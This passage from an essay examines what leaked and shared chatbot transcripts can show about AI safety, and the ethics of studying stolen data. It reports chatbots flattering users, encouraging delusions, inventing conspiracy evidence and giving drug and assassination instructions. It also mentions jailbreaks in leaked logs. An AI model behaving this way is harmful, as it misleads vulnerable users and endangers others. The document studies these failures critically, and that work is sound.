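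Individual chats are better evidence. One user typed a fragment about Google's parent company Alphabet, the Pixar film *Monsters, Inc.* and a plan for global domination. ChatGPT offered to "line up the pieces" and described the film as an allegory of a "corporate New World Order". The user may have been joking, but ChatGPT invented evidence for a conspiracy theory when it could have said there was none.

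The Journal looked specifically for delusions. From its 96,000 transcripts, it reviewed more than 100 unusually long ones and identified dozens with delusional characteristics. Landymore describes several of them in *Leaked Logs Show ChatGPT Coaxing Users Into Psychosis About Antichrist, Aliens*. In one, ChatGPT claimed to be in contact with aliens and told the user it came from a planet called Lyra. In another, it predicted that the Antichrist would cause a financial apocalypse within two months.

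In a third conversation, which lasted nearly five hours, a user developed a new theory of physics called "The Orion Equation" with ChatGPT's help. Asia Business Daily's *After a 5-Hour Chat with ChatGPT* describes the user as a gas station worker. When the user wanted a break because they were "going crazy thinking about this", ChatGPT replied that they were not crazy and that some of the greatest ideas had come from people outside universities. A safety researcher would want to study this response because ChatGPT argued against the user's clear warning.

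The Journal chose the longest chats, where earlier research gives reason to expect delusions, although Landymore calls them a "random assortment". Dividing the dozens of delusional chats by 100 would therefore exaggerate how common such chats are, while dividing by 96,000 would probably understate it because the Journal's staff did not review the rest.

Moore and colleagues also found chatbots encouraging delusions in the 19 logs donated to them. The donors knew they had been harmed, whereas some users in the Journal's chats may have shared them because they were proud of a discovery. Two collections with such different biases are unlikely to contain the same failure by coincidence, so this is the best-supported safety finding from exposed chats.

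### Harmful instructions

Fortune (2025) reviewed some of the Grok chats that search engines had indexed. In one, Grok told a user how to make a Class A drug, the most tightly controlled category in British law. In another, it gave detailed instructions for assassinating Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok. Both chats broke xAI's rules against using Grok to harm people. The OECD's *Grok Chatbot Leaks Hundreds of Thousands of User Conversations via Search Engines* (2025) also mentions dangerous instructions, but it is an AI-generated summary and adds no independent evidence.

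Someone who asks Grok how to kill its owner is quite likely testing it, but that hardly matters here, because a safeguard that fails for a curious tester would also fail for a murderer who typed the same words. The chats don't show how dangerous the answers were. A chemist would have to judge whether the drug recipe works. If it is vague or wrong, the safeguard still failed, but the recipe wouldn't help a criminal much.

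### Emotional reliance and companion apps

Gizmodo reports that about 10% of the conversations in the Post's analysis involved people talking to ChatGPT about their emotions, while OpenAI's own figure was under 3%. The Post counted conversations and OpenAI counted messages, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI played down how many people rely on its product. Suppose that one conversation in ten involves emotions, and that a quarter of the messages in those conversations are emotional. If all conversations are equally long, 2.5% of all messages are emotional, which is consistent with both figures.

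The two samples also differ, because OpenAI can draw on its full records while the Post had only the chats people had shared. Neither figure measures dependence. Someone who asks a chatbot once for help with a difficult conversation with their sister has talked about emotions without depending on it. To detect dependence, a researcher would need the same person's chats over weeks or months, and a share link usually contains only one chat.

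There seem to be no academic studies of hacked or exposed companion-app conversations, despite the breaches at Muah.AI and its competitors. Most of what is known about these breaches comes from journalists and security companies, who wanted to show what had leaked and did not measure how the AI behaved.

Academics have also studied chats that users posted as screenshots or donated. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) draws on 110,258 posts by users of the companion app Replika and 40,243 accompanying images, mostly screenshots of their chats. The researchers collected these themselves because no database of harm from AI companions existed. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI. The researchers removed role-play unconnected to the user's real identity and chats too short to be meaningful, which left 145. Both studies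 have the same weakness as share links, because they depend on what users chose to show.

The closest thing to a study of exposed companion chats comes from the security company UpGuard, which searched for badly protected servers running llama.cpp, free software for running AI models on one's own computer. Kost (2025) reports in *Security Flaw in AI Chatbots Exposes Explicit User Fantasies* that UpGuard found about 400 exposed systems, 117 of which were leaking prompts. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, UpGuard collected new data every minute for 24 hours and gathered about 1,000 prompts in several languages.

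Two of the servers were generating sexual role-play involving child characters, which shows that some people run AI models with no effective safeguard against such material. The number of people involved is unknown, because a handful of heavy users could produce 1,000 prompts in a day and UpGuard could not identify the services behind the servers. UpGuard considered the overall risk from llama.cpp leaks low because so few of these servers exist.

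### Findings about users

Many results from exposed chats describe how people use chatbots and have little to do with safety. In ShareChat, 39.6% of requests were for information. Grok cited posts on X 40,624 times, more than three times as often as it cited Wikipedia.

Yan and colleagues also had an AI model judge whether each chatbot had done what its users asked. By this measure, Claude fully met 88% of requests and Perplexity 67%. These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the chatbots, because the chats come from different periods, people use Perplexity mainly as a search engine, and the Claude figure is based on fewer than a thousand conversations.

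Digital Digging's best-known cases are also mostly about users. In one, an Italian-speaking user who claimed to be a lawyer for an energy company asked how to get the lowest price from an Amazonian community that the company wanted to displace for a dam. Digital Digging quotes the user's questions but none of ChatGPT's answers, so readers cannot tell whether the chatbot helped or objected. In another, a user had ChatGPT write most of an academic paper, submitted it and got a grade. A third user asked for a story criticising the president of Egypt. ChatGPT complied, but the exposure put the user in danger because details in the chat could have led the authorities to them.

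Gizmodo's *Leaked ChatGPT Conversations* adds that Digital Digging found chats from victims of domestic violence who were planning their escape. Those chats could show whether ChatGPT gives safe advice in an emergency, but they are also among the conversations that people should be least willing to share.

Mollaeefar and colleagues measured how often users disclose private information. Their software found at least one disclosure in 8,131 of 100,342 chats, or about 8%. It rated 76% of the disclosures as low-risk, but a few involved passwords, health records or information about children. In long conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter. The team had deleted the chatbots' answers, so the study cannot show whether the chatbots encouraged people to reveal more.

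The 8% figure may be far too low. Three experts read a sample of 200 conversations to test the software. The software had found no disclosures in 117 of them, but at least two of the three experts saw a disclosure in 31 of those 117. If the software missed disclosures at that rate throughout the collection, nearly a third of the conversations would contain one. The sample may not be typical, since the team deliberately included conversations with and without disclosures, but the test gives little reason to rely on the 8% figure.

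*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) is more directly relevant to safety. It examines whether people check what chatbots tell them, using 489,283 chatbot answers from ShareChat and WildChat, each paired with the user's next message. An AI model sorted the user messages into those that accepted the answer, asked for support or disputed it. When an answer contained something to check, users questioned or disputed it 30.3% of the time in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat.

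So people don't question most answers, at least in the chat. Some will have looked the answer up elsewhere, which transcripts don't record. The data also leave out people who quit after the answer, because the method needs a next message. The gap between the two collections is hard to interpret. ShareChat's users may be more critical, or people may like to share chats in which they caught the chatbot making a mistake. Biswas and Lin acknowledge that their labels have limits. One person checked 200 replies of each kind and agreed with the AI model on 89% of the requests for support and 92% of the disputes, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

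They also found that 31.9% of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.33% contained a written web address. People may trust a chatbot too much when it cites experts without naming them. The saved copies may have lost some links that users saw, so the true gap could be smaller.

### Can a single transcript prove a failure?

A share link is better evidence than a screenshot because the conversation appears on the chatbot company's website, where a user cannot simply type new words into the chatbot's side. A copy in the Internet Archive also carries a date. Hacked files lack both protections, so the thief could add or change lines before posting them, and the company that holds the originals has little reason to help anyone check.

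Even a genuine page can contain invented material. 404 Media referred to "alleged texts of non-disclosure agreements" in the chats that a researcher copied from Google's results, a sensible caution because anyone can paste anything into a chatbot. Landymore points out in *Leaked ChatGPT Conversation Shows User Identified as Lawyer* that the supposed lawyer in the Amazon case may have been testing ChatGPT's guardrails. Digital Digging said it had verified details and identities as far as it could, but it withheld the links to protect the users, so other journalists had to take its word for this.

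A user's pretence matters little when the failure being studied is a chatbot giving out a drug recipe, but it matters a great deal in a study of delusions. A bored user who plays a prophet to see what ChatGPT will say has suffered no harm, but the transcript may look the same as one from someone in a psychotic episode.

Some people have a commercial reason to stage conversations. Fortune reported that marketers were discussing scripted Grok chats as a way to influence search results. A chat in which Grok warmly recommends a company's product could look like sycophancy or hidden advertising when in fact the company wrote the prompts. ChatGPT also lets users edit a message and try again, so someone who needed twenty attempts to get a shocking reply can share only the last one.

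Exposed conversations also leave out some of what shaped the chatbot's answers. A chatbot follows a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company or the developer of an app. Users can add their own instructions, and some chatbots remember details from earlier conversations. A claim by ChatGPT to come from another planet would be a serious failure, unless a user had told it to speak as an alien.

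Memory could be especially important for delusions. Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project, told the Journal that ChatGPT's memory was particularly damaging because it made people feel "seen, heard, validated". A shared transcript may therefore leave out one cause of the delusion it records. Donated chats can also omit relevant context. Those in *When Chatbots Accommodate* do not include the settings that users or platforms had chosen, so its results for Character.AI average over many user-designed characters. The prompts that UpGuard collected did include character descriptions, which made them more informative in this respect than shared or donated chats.

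Finally, a transcript is evidence about the model that wrote it. ShareChat records the model version for ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini but not for Claude or Perplexity. Gizmodo notes that the Post's chats probably took place before OpenAI tried to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. Companies have since replaced the models involved, but the prompts that led to old failures are still useful for testing current models.

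A careful researcher can deal with many of these doubts. If the page is genuine, the model's version is known and the same prompt produces a similar answer without special instructions, the failure was probably real. One such transcript is enough to refute a company's claim that its chatbot never does something.

### Why shared chats cannot give a rate

Finding out how often a failure happens is much harder. A conversation enters ShareChat only if its user creates a link and the Internet Archive finds it. Yan and colleagues note that people often post these links on X, Reddit and Discord, which favours chats that people wanted others to see. Mollaeefar and colleagues had links to 123,961 chats but could not retrieve about 17% of them, partly because users or companies had made them inaccessible. Users with the most to regret may have been the most likely to withdraw their chats.

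Yan and colleagues argue that shared chats also have an advantage over WildChat, whose users knew that researchers were collecting their conversations and may have behaved differently as a result. People usually decide to share a chat after it ends, when the decision can no longer affect what they wrote. This is a fair point, but using shared chats replaces one bias with another, as the team acknowledges.

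Yan and colleagues see signs of self-selection in ShareChat's figures for toxic language. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, compared with 6.05% in WildChat and 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. These figures are weak evidence of self-selection, though it is plausible that people keep their most toxic chats private. ShareChat's rate is only slightly lower than that of LMSYS-Chat-1M, even though many LMSYS-Chat-1M users were provoking the models. The gap with WildChat could come from WildChat's own skew towards sexual material. Yan and colleagues also took the two older figures from the WildChat paper instead of running the tool again, so any change to the tool would affect the comparison. Without a figure for ordinary use, nobody can tell which of the three collections is closest to it.

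Mollaeefar and colleagues go further and call their 8% a "lower bound". They reason that people share chats they consider suitable for others, so private chats must contain more personal information. This is plausible but far from certain. People may be especially likely to share a chat about their CV or a family trip with a friend, and those chats are full of names and places.

An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose people have a million conversations with a chatbot, 2% of which contain a failure, and users share 0.1% of the conversations without one. If users find the failures funny or shocking, they might share 0.4% of the conversations that contain them. If the failures are embarrassing, they might share only 0.02%.

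| | Failures are shocking | Failures are embarrassing |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Number of these that users share | 80 | 4 |
| Conversations without a failure | 980,000 | 980,000 |
| Number of these that users share | 980 | 980 |
| Failures among shared conversations | 80 of 1,060, or about 7.5% | 4 of 984, or about 0.4% |

The chatbot is equally bad in both cases, but a researcher who sees only the shared chats would think it nearly twenty times worse in the first. More data would not help, because even with a hundred million conversations, the rate in the shared chats would still be 7.5% or 0.4%.

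The general rule is simple if the rate is written as odds, meaning the number of conversations with a failure for each one without.

Odds among shared chats = odds among all chats × (share rate for failures ÷ share rate for other chats)

In the first case, 2% of all chats are failures, and users are four times as likely to share a failure as any other chat. Failures therefore make up about 7.5% of shared chats (8 of every 106).

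Researchers have to estimate the failure rate across all chats from the chats that users shared. Suppose that 5% of shared chats contain a failure. If users are four times as likely to share a failure as any other chat, the rate across all chats is about 1.3%. If they are only a fifth as likely to share a failure, it is about 21%. Outsiders do not know how likely users are to share failures compared with other chats, so they cannot choose between these estimates.

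The ratio also differs from one failure to another. People readily post ridiculous arithmetic mistakes but hardly ever post conversations in which they told a chatbot they wanted to die. Shared chats therefore cannot reliably show which failures are more common. They can prove that a failure exists and set a minimum for the number of times it has happened. For example, the Journal's work shows that dozens of people had delusional conversations with ChatGPT, but not whether the true number was hundreds or millions.

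The Post gave a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points for results based on 500 chats. That margin applies only to the 47,000 chats the Post analysed, not to everything people say to ChatGPT. It indicates how far results from a random 500 are likely to stray from the figure for the whole pool. With 500 chats, the usual formula gives a margin of at most 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500), or 4.38 points. Adjusting for a pool of 47,000 chats lowers it to 4.36, which matches the Post's figure.

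Coding all 47,000 chats would have eliminated the margin of error without reducing the bias. To remove the bias, the Post would have needed to know how often users share each kind of conversation. Only OpenAI could estimate that, by comparing shared chats with a random sample of unshared ones.

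## What happened when other fields used stolen data?

Researchers cannot tell from shared chats how often a chatbot fails, and the full logs they would need are private. Researchers in other fields have had the same problem with records that companies, governments or criminal gangs kept private until somebody took them and put them online. Security researchers have studied stolen passwords for well over a decade with little protest. Social scientists have been more divided about using stolen data, and at least one team turned down a stolen file it badly wanted.

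### Password lists

In 2009 hackers stole the user database of RockYou, which made applications for social networks. RockYou had stored its users' passwords unencrypted, so anyone who downloaded the file could read them. *DALock* (2020), a paper on stopping password guessing, counts 14,341,564 different passwords in the list.

Surveys are a poor substitute for leaked password lists. People who invent a password for a study have nothing to protect, and people who describe their own habits may make them sound better than they are. As Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin*, a leaked list shows what people chose when they thought nobody would see it. Researchers can run a guessing program against the list, count how many passwords the program finds within a given number of guesses, and work out which password rules make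 accounts safer. Anupam Das and colleagues combined a survey with several hundred thousand leaked passwords to find out how people reuse passwords on different sites. They matched accounts using scrambled email addresses, so they did not need to work with the addresses themselves.

This research has produced defences. Many websites lock an account after a fixed number of wrong passwords, which stops attackers but also shuts out owners who mistype. *DALock* describes a system that counts a wrong guess more heavily if it is a popular password, because attackers try those first. A website therefore needs data on how popular each password is. The system was tested on stolen lists from RockYou and LinkedIn, and on figures that Yahoo had agreed to release.

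The same lists also help attackers. Markus Dürmuth and colleagues used them to test OMEN, a guessing program that beat the best existing ones. *Universal Neural-Cracking-Machines* (2023) describes software that lets a website's administrators model their users' likely passwords, and concedes that attackers could use it too. Its authors used only passwords that were readable in the original leak and did not try to crack the rest.

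Researchers have differed over how to handle leaked password lists. Matt Weir and colleagues treated them as confidential and shared them only with researchers who agreed to ethical standards. Joseph Bonneau took care not to make any user data more public than it already was. In 2015, Mark Burnett, an independent security researcher, published 10 million usernames and passwords because students and academics kept asking for his collection. He first removed the part that showed which website each came from.

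About a year later, another group persuaded Yahoo to release password statistics for nearly 70 million users. The figures show how many people shared the most common password, the second most common and so on, but not what the passwords were. Researchers can use them to calculate how many accounts an attacker could open with ten guesses each, but not to train a program that guesses passwords, which requires the text. *Universal Neural-Cracking-Machines* calls leaks the only way to do its research. That is probably right for its own question, but password researchers with other questions no longer have this excuse.

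For *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach* (2023), another team took the stolen customer data of a company that sells cryptocurrency wallets, deleted everything except the email addresses, and invited the victims to take a survey. This let the victims decide whether to take part. But an unexpected email from someone who found your address in a stolen file looks a lot like a scam, and it would be far more alarming if the file also held your conversations with an AI girlfriend.

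### Attack services and criminal forums

Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood somebody else's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Selling these attacks is almost always illegal. Several booters' databases have leaked, exposing customers' account details, payments, support messages and a log of every attack.

Outsiders had tried to count these attacks with honeypots, decoy computers that attackers mistake for useful machines. A honeypot records only the attacks that pass through it, so researchers at Cambridge compared their honeypot data with a booter's own log to find out how many attacks they had missed. Outside researchers who study chatbots have the same difficulty, because they can collect the failures that reach them but can't count the total.

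The booter studies were fairly restrained. José Jair Santanna and colleagues analysed 15 booters using attack logs, payments, prices and numbers of users. This didn't require anyone to read the support messages, and the researchers published no personal details.

Using private messages is harder to justify. In 2016 hackers leaked the database of nulled.io, a forum for trading hacking tools and stolen accounts, with 536,064 user accounts and 800,593 personal messages. Such messages can show deals that members never mention in public. But Hughes, Pastrana and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Art of Cybercrime Community Research* that they may also contain details of crime victims and ordinary messages from people who broke no law. Leaked data also goes out of date quickly, because members who hear of a leak may change their behaviour or move to another forum. Some researchers republished leaked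 forum databases without removing the private information, which made it available to criminals as well as other researchers.

Ethics boards have not treated leaked forums consistently. *Towards Automatic Discovery of Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2018) used a leaked copy of the Antichat forum, and an ethics board exempted the study because the data was public and the researchers were not analysing personal information. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (2026) used AI language models to analyse another leaked forum, with approval from ethics committees at two universities. The team removed as many identifying details as it could, did not reveal where the data came from, and considered the risk to members minimal partly because the breach was about ten years old. Most leaked chatbot conversations are far more recent, and if safety researchers waited ten years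 to study them, the chatbots involved would no longer be in use.

### The Carna scan

In 2012 an anonymous hacker took over about 420,000 devices whose owners had never changed the default password, and used them to try to find every active address on the internet. The hijacked devices became known as the Carna botnet. The hacker published the results for anyone to use.

CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, could check these results because it monitors a "darknet", a block of addresses with no computers behind them. It confirmed that the scan had taken place, but found that Carna's logs listed many of these empty addresses as active. The hijacked devices had sent four kinds of test message to each address. All four had reached CAIDA for the addresses correctly logged as inactive, but one was missing for those wrongly logged as active. CAIDA suspects that intermediary computers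 near some of the hijacked devices had intercepted that message and answered it, so the devices recorded replies from computers that did not exist. According to CAIDA's *Carna botnet scans confirmed*, the hacker's published maps seemed unaffected because they relied on other kinds of reply.

CAIDA could find this error only because it had its own record of the same scan. A researcher who downloads a hacked chat database usually has nothing to compare it with.

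Other researchers found further technical problems, and the data turned out to have little value. Thomas and colleagues argue that researchers could already scan the internet lawfully and get better results. *Knowledge-Base Practicality for Cybersecurity Research Ethics Evaluation* (2020) is slightly less critical, because the Carna scan came out before ZMap, a tool that made lawful scanning much easier. It also notes that the hacker limited the load on the devices and removed some malware. It still lists Carna among the field's condemned works, because the hacker broke into the devices and then released everything.

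The data also created a problem for researchers who had taken no part in the scan. Malécot and Inoue realised that their own records of Carna's messages amounted to a list of devices that anyone could take over. They kept the list confidential while they looked for an acceptable way to deal with it. Secrecy helped prevent misuse of the list, but it didn't make the devices secure. In 2016 criminals exploited the same weakness to build the Mirai botnet, and Thomas and colleagues admit that security researchers had failed to deal with the danger Carna revealed.

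In another case, researchers were prosecuted for collecting the data themselves. In 2010 a group called Goatse Security found that an AT&T web service gave out the email addresses of iPad owners. The group collected 114,000 addresses, although a handful would have proved that the flaw existed. It then passed the addresses to the news site Gawker without telling AT&T. One member received a 41-month prison sentence, but an appeals court later overturned the conviction because the trial was held in the wrong state.

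### The Patreon hack

Nathaniel Poor and Roei Davidson study crowdfunding. In August 2015 they wanted to collect project pages from Patreon, a crowdfunding site, but could not find a way to list every project, and the company did not answer their email. In October, hackers published the whole site, about 15 gigabytes of data. It contained the project information the researchers wanted, along with private messages, email addresses and passwords.

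Poor and Davidson (2016) call this "such a gift" in *The Ethics of Using Hacked Data*, their account of the case. At first they disagreed about whether to accept it. They asked a mailing list of internet researchers. A few said they would not use the data, and nobody said they would use it without reservations. Poor and Davidson declined it, mainly because they could not reliably separate public from private material, might see private messages while cleaning the file, and could get most of what they needed in other ways.

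Thomas and colleagues add that the pair did not need the hacked file, since they could also have got the data for their research by collecting Patreon's public pages. But Poor and Davidson had already tried that, and feared that a partial sample would leave them unsure of their conclusions. Giving up the complete dataset was therefore a bigger sacrifice than Thomas and colleagues make it sound. The pair could make it because nobody would come to harm if a study of crowdfunding was a little less certain.

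### Ashley Madison

In August 2015 hackers published the user records of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. The records included more than 30 million email addresses, often with names, home addresses, payment histories and sexual orientations. *Ethical Conundrums* (Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton et al., 2025) reports that people used the data to expose users, and that as a result relationships broke down, some users killed themselves, and some went to prison in countries that ban homosexuality.

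Waldek and colleagues found only one academic study of the data, although Research Whisperer, a blog for academics, had listed five in 2018. Three of those five analyzed groups of people. In two of them, finance researchers used the company names in email addresses to estimate how many of a firm's staff had accounts, then compared the estimate with corporate fraud or with what the firm paid to borrow. In the third, two geographers compared American cities.

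The other two studies were about individuals. John Griffin and colleagues searched the data for chief executives and finance chiefs and compared the results with their companies' misconduct. Kodi Arfer and Jason Jones compared membership with voter registration records to find out which party's supporters used the site most. Researchers doing this have to connect real people with an adultery site, even if they publish only averages.

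Password research helps protect people like those in the stolen lists, but a study of Ashley Madison users' party membership has no obvious benefit for them. A work email address in the file is weak evidence that its owner used the site, because somebody else could have typed it in.

Have I Been Pwned, the breach register, handled the Ashley Madison data more carefully than some of the academics did. The site normally lets anyone look up any email address, but its owner, Troy Hunt, did not allow this for Ashley Madison because a suspicious spouse or employer could have used it.

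### The OkCupid release

In 2016 two Danish graduate students used software to collect profiles from the dating site OkCupid and published them for other researchers to use. The data included usernames, ages, locations and sexual preferences. When critics objected, the students replied that the information was already public. Their university distanced itself from them but took no disciplinary action. The Open Science Framework, which hosted the data, removed it after OkCupid made a copyright claim.

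OkCupid's users had chosen to show their profiles to people on a dating site, much as ChatGPT's users chose to show a conversation to a friend. The students had not broken into anything, but they made it easy to search all the profiles at once, for any purpose, and left the usernames in.

Waldek and colleagues compare this with an earlier study by Kim and Escobedo-Land, who had OkCupid's permission to use its data. Their 2015 journal article also included identifiable information but caused no comparable scandal. The information stayed available until two other researchers, Xiao and Ma, who described the case in 2021, persuaded them to redact it. OkCupid's permission did not protect its users, and the lack of a scandal meant only that few people had noticed. An AI company's permission to study its logs would not by itself protect the people in them.

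### Diplomatic cables and the Panama Papers

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks about 700,000 government documents, many of them diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks first shared the unredacted cables with selected journalists. Some journalists then published a password they thought had expired. It unlocked a copy already circulating online, and every cable became public.

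Scholars have since used the documents to study American relations with South Africa, tobacco smuggling in Italy and North Korea's arms trade. The Register (2021) reports that researchers have also built models of armed conflict from them. None of the studies that Thomas and colleagues examined discussed the ethics of using the cables. One author said that the documents he used had been declassified, but Thomas and colleagues found no evidence of this.

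Scholars who use classified material can also get their institutions into trouble. In a 2015 talk at Purdue University, the journalist Barton Gellman showed some of the secret documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. Purdue does classified work for the US government, so it had to treat the slides as a security breach, and the recording of the talk was destroyed.

The Panama Papers came from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies. A source passed the firm's database to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which shared it with an international group of journalists. From 2016 they published stories about world leaders and celebrities who had used the firm. Economists soon began using the data too. O'Donovan and colleagues calculated that the leak reduced the market value of 397 implicated companies by US$135 billion, or 0.7%. Omartian used the data to study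 new tax laws and found that they had changed how people used offshore companies. Economists could hardly have collected this data by survey, since people who hide money from tax authorities are unlikely to disclose it to researchers.

These papers did not explicitly discuss ethics either, but they are easier to defend. The leak exposed wealthy and powerful people to scrutiny they had paid to avoid. It also exposed clients who had done nothing illegal, though economists could measure the effect of a tax law without naming any of them.

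### How often researchers consulted an ethics board

Thomas and colleagues examined 28 papers that used data of illicit origin. Twelve had an ethics section. Two reported approval from an ethics board, two said they were exempt, and 24 did not mention a board. In both approved studies, researchers had sought approval because they were also running a survey or other research with participants. None of the 28 reported that a board had approved the use of the illicit data itself.

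Both exemptions went to studies of booters, one of them by members of the audit team. The boards reasoned that the data involved no human subjects or no personally identifiable information. Thomas and colleagues reject this reasoning, even though their own study had benefited from it. They argue that the researchers were measuring human behaviour and might have identified people if they had tried.

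They chose the papers partly for discussing ethics, so the true share with an ethics section was probably lower than 12 in 28. But a board may still have reviewed a paper that doesn't mention one. When Leetaru (2016) raised the question in the mailing-list thread *irb approach to data like panama papers / wikileaks / etc?*, researchers from several major American institutions had already shared their boards' approval forms with him. Arfer said in a blog discussion that a board at UCLA had certified the Ashley Madison study as exempt, apparently after a full committee review and long exchanges with a lawyer.

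Later audits cover more papers, but not specifically papers that use stolen data. Hughes and colleagues reviewed 99 articles on online criminal communities, about 19% of which used leaked data. Eleven had approval from an ethics board, six were exempt and 82 did not mention a board. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez et al., 2025) covers all 1,154 papers from four leading security conferences in 2024. Of these, 839 did not discuss ethics, though most of those were theoretical or proposed new systems. All but 17 of the 116 papers that involved human subjects mentioned a board. So security researchers usually consult boards when they think of their work as research on people, but many have not thought of stolen data that way. One of the four conferences, USENIX Security, has required every submission to discuss ethics since 2025.

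Natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, is the research field closest to chatbot transcripts, and it has the weakest record of seeking ethical review. *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* (2021) found that researchers had sought an ethics board's approval for fewer than 0.8% of the papers it examined from 2006 onward, and almost never for reusing existing data. Many of the researchers best equipped to analyse leaked chats therefore come from a field where seeking such approval was never normal practice.

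*Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026) found a similar gap in studies of data taken from an online archive of scientific papers. Most did not discuss ethics, even when they looked for plagiarism or misconduct. The three papers that searched the archive's files for secrets left in by accident all discussed ethics, in 420 to 1,098 words. Researchers seem to skip the subject when the data looks ordinary and the danger isn't obvious.

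### Accepted uses, condemned uses and chatbot transcripts

People who took or published the data themselves, such as the Carna hacker, Goatse Security and the OkCupid students, have drawn the harshest criticism. Waldek and colleagues suggest that the geographers who used Ashley Madison data escaped controversy partly because they were distant from the hack and partly because they carefully removed identities. Distance from the theft affects how complicit researchers are, but it does not protect the people whose data was stolen.

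The case for using stolen data also depends heavily on whether there is a lawful alternative. Having one weakened the case for using the Patreon and Carna data, and the lack of one strengthened the case for using booter logs and the Panama Papers. A post on the website of SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions, used this reasoning to predict that scholars would use the Ashley Madison leak more than the OkCupid one, because they could get data similar to OkCupid's by working with any large dating site.

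Leaked chats do not match any of these cases exactly:

| Data | What one record can reveal | What researchers wanted to understand | Lawful alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password lists | A password, sometimes with an email address | How people choose passwords | Yahoo's statistics, for some questions |
| Booter databases | A customer's payments and targets | A criminal business | Honeypots, which miss some attacks |
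| Ashley Madison | A person's interest in an affair | The users themselves | Surveys, which people may not answer honestly |
| Panama Papers | A client's hidden finances | Tax avoidance by companies and the rich | Almost none |
| Leaked chats | Anything the user typed | How a company's product behaves | Public and donated chats, for some questions |

Chats are much more like the private messages from nulled.io than like passwords. A program can count passwords without anyone reading them, but a person or an AI model has to read what a suicidal user wrote to judge whether a chatbot gave safe advice. Users can also change a stolen password, but they can't make a leaked account of abuse private again. Removing names may not be enough to hide who wrote a chat, as the search records that AOL released in 2006 showed.

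A better source might look like Yahoo's statistics. AI companies already publish figures about their users' conversations, but mostly as finished percentages, whereas Yahoo released counts that other researchers could analyse themselves. Counts would work less well for chats, though, because a safety researcher often needs to see how a conversation went wrong, while password researchers could learn a lot from how often each password occurred.

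The best argument for using leaked chats is that they also record what a company's product did. Like the Panama Papers, they could expose a powerful institution that controls the evidence about its own conduct. But the Panama Papers journalists were investigating Mossack Fonseca's clients too, whereas a chatbot's users are bystanders whose secrets are in the same file as the company's failures. A researcher cannot simply delete the users' messages, because an answer such as "yes, you should stop taking it" may be harmless or deadly depending on the question.

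*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) contains an invented case that is closer to leaked chatbot conversations than any of the real ones. Thieves steal a company's job applications and the AI model it uses to match applicants with jobs, then post both online. A research group downloads a copy. Many applicants then ask for the data to be deleted everywhere, and all the public copies disappear. The group still has its copy and could use it to find out whether the AI is biased. The applicants might benefit most from that study, because a biased system would have harmed them, but many of them have asked for the data to be deleted.

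## Is it wrong to use stolen data that is already public?

A researcher who downloads a hacked chat file did not break into anything, and ignoring the file will not make it private again. Some researchers think this is enough to make using the file acceptable. Others think that using it makes them complicit in the theft, encourages more thefts or wrongs the users a second time. Several arguments that work well for stolen passwords fail for conversations.

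### Five common justifications

Thomas and colleagues found that researchers gave five reasons for using data of illicit origin: others had already used it, it was public, using it would do no additional harm, criminals were using it anyway, and the research needed it.

Thomas and colleagues examined five password studies, three of which justified using leaked data partly by pointing to earlier studies that had used the same leaks. They call this a poor argument, because published work is not always ethical and a new study may do something different with the data. A researcher who applied the argument to chats would have to assume that an earlier team had settled the ethics and that the new study intrudes no further. But no paper in their audit reported an ethics board's approval for the illicit data itself, so a long line of precedents may contain no real review. Studies of chats also differ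 greatly in how much they intrude. Counting private disclosures with software, as Mollaeefar and colleagues did, is much less invasive than reading the conversations of people who seem to be losing touch with reality. Researchers cannot make the argument for hacked companion-app chats, because there seem to be no academic studies to cite.

The Register reports that the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena accept that using public hacked data may be lawful, but still want a clear ethical justification. Responsible Data, a website on data ethics, quotes the scholars danah boyd and Kate Crawford making much the same point about access in general. The view that public data is free to use still has some appeal, because anyone can read the file, journalists already have, and one more reader seems to change nothing.

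With chats, the argument also depends on treating available messages as if people had already read them. Strangers can read nearly every message in a file of 300 million, but hardly any of them will ever read a particular one. A researcher who uses an AI model to find every user who mentions suicide creates a list that did not exist before. *How to throw the race*, an article on research with online data, raises the question of whether researchers' responsibilities change when their tools make the data more sensitive, and for chats they surely do. Public access can also end, as it did for the 302.ai files, and anyone who kept a copy would then hold private data.

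Researchers who promise no additional harm have a better argument, but Thomas and colleagues accept it only if the researchers identify nobody and store the data securely where necessary. They also point out that some material does harm whenever anyone looks at it. Each viewing of an image of child abuse, for example, counts as further abuse of the child. Few people would say the same of a password, and an account of a rape that someone typed to a chatbot falls in between. A researcher who studies such chats has to assume that reading them does no harm, that the research copy will never leak, and that the results will hurt nobody.

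Results can hurt people even when they name no one. Bioethics Today's *Ashley Madison & Using Stolen Data* gives the example of a news report that some percentage of Vatican employees use sex sites, which could stigmatise everyone who works there. A published figure for how many Muah.AI users asked for sexual images of children would likewise cast suspicion on everyone whose email address is in that breach. One careful team probably adds very little to the harm the hackers did, but each team that stores a copy of the data creates another place it can leak from.

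Four of the five password studies argued that criminals already had the data. This argument works well for passwords because attackers and defenders both need to know which ones people choose. But a criminal with a file of chats would probably use it to blackmail or defraud the people in it, and studying the chatbot's answers protects nobody from that. The argument does fit research on jailbreaks, since leaked logs may contain some that worked and attackers can copy them. A researcher can find them first and report them to the company without reading anyone's confessions.

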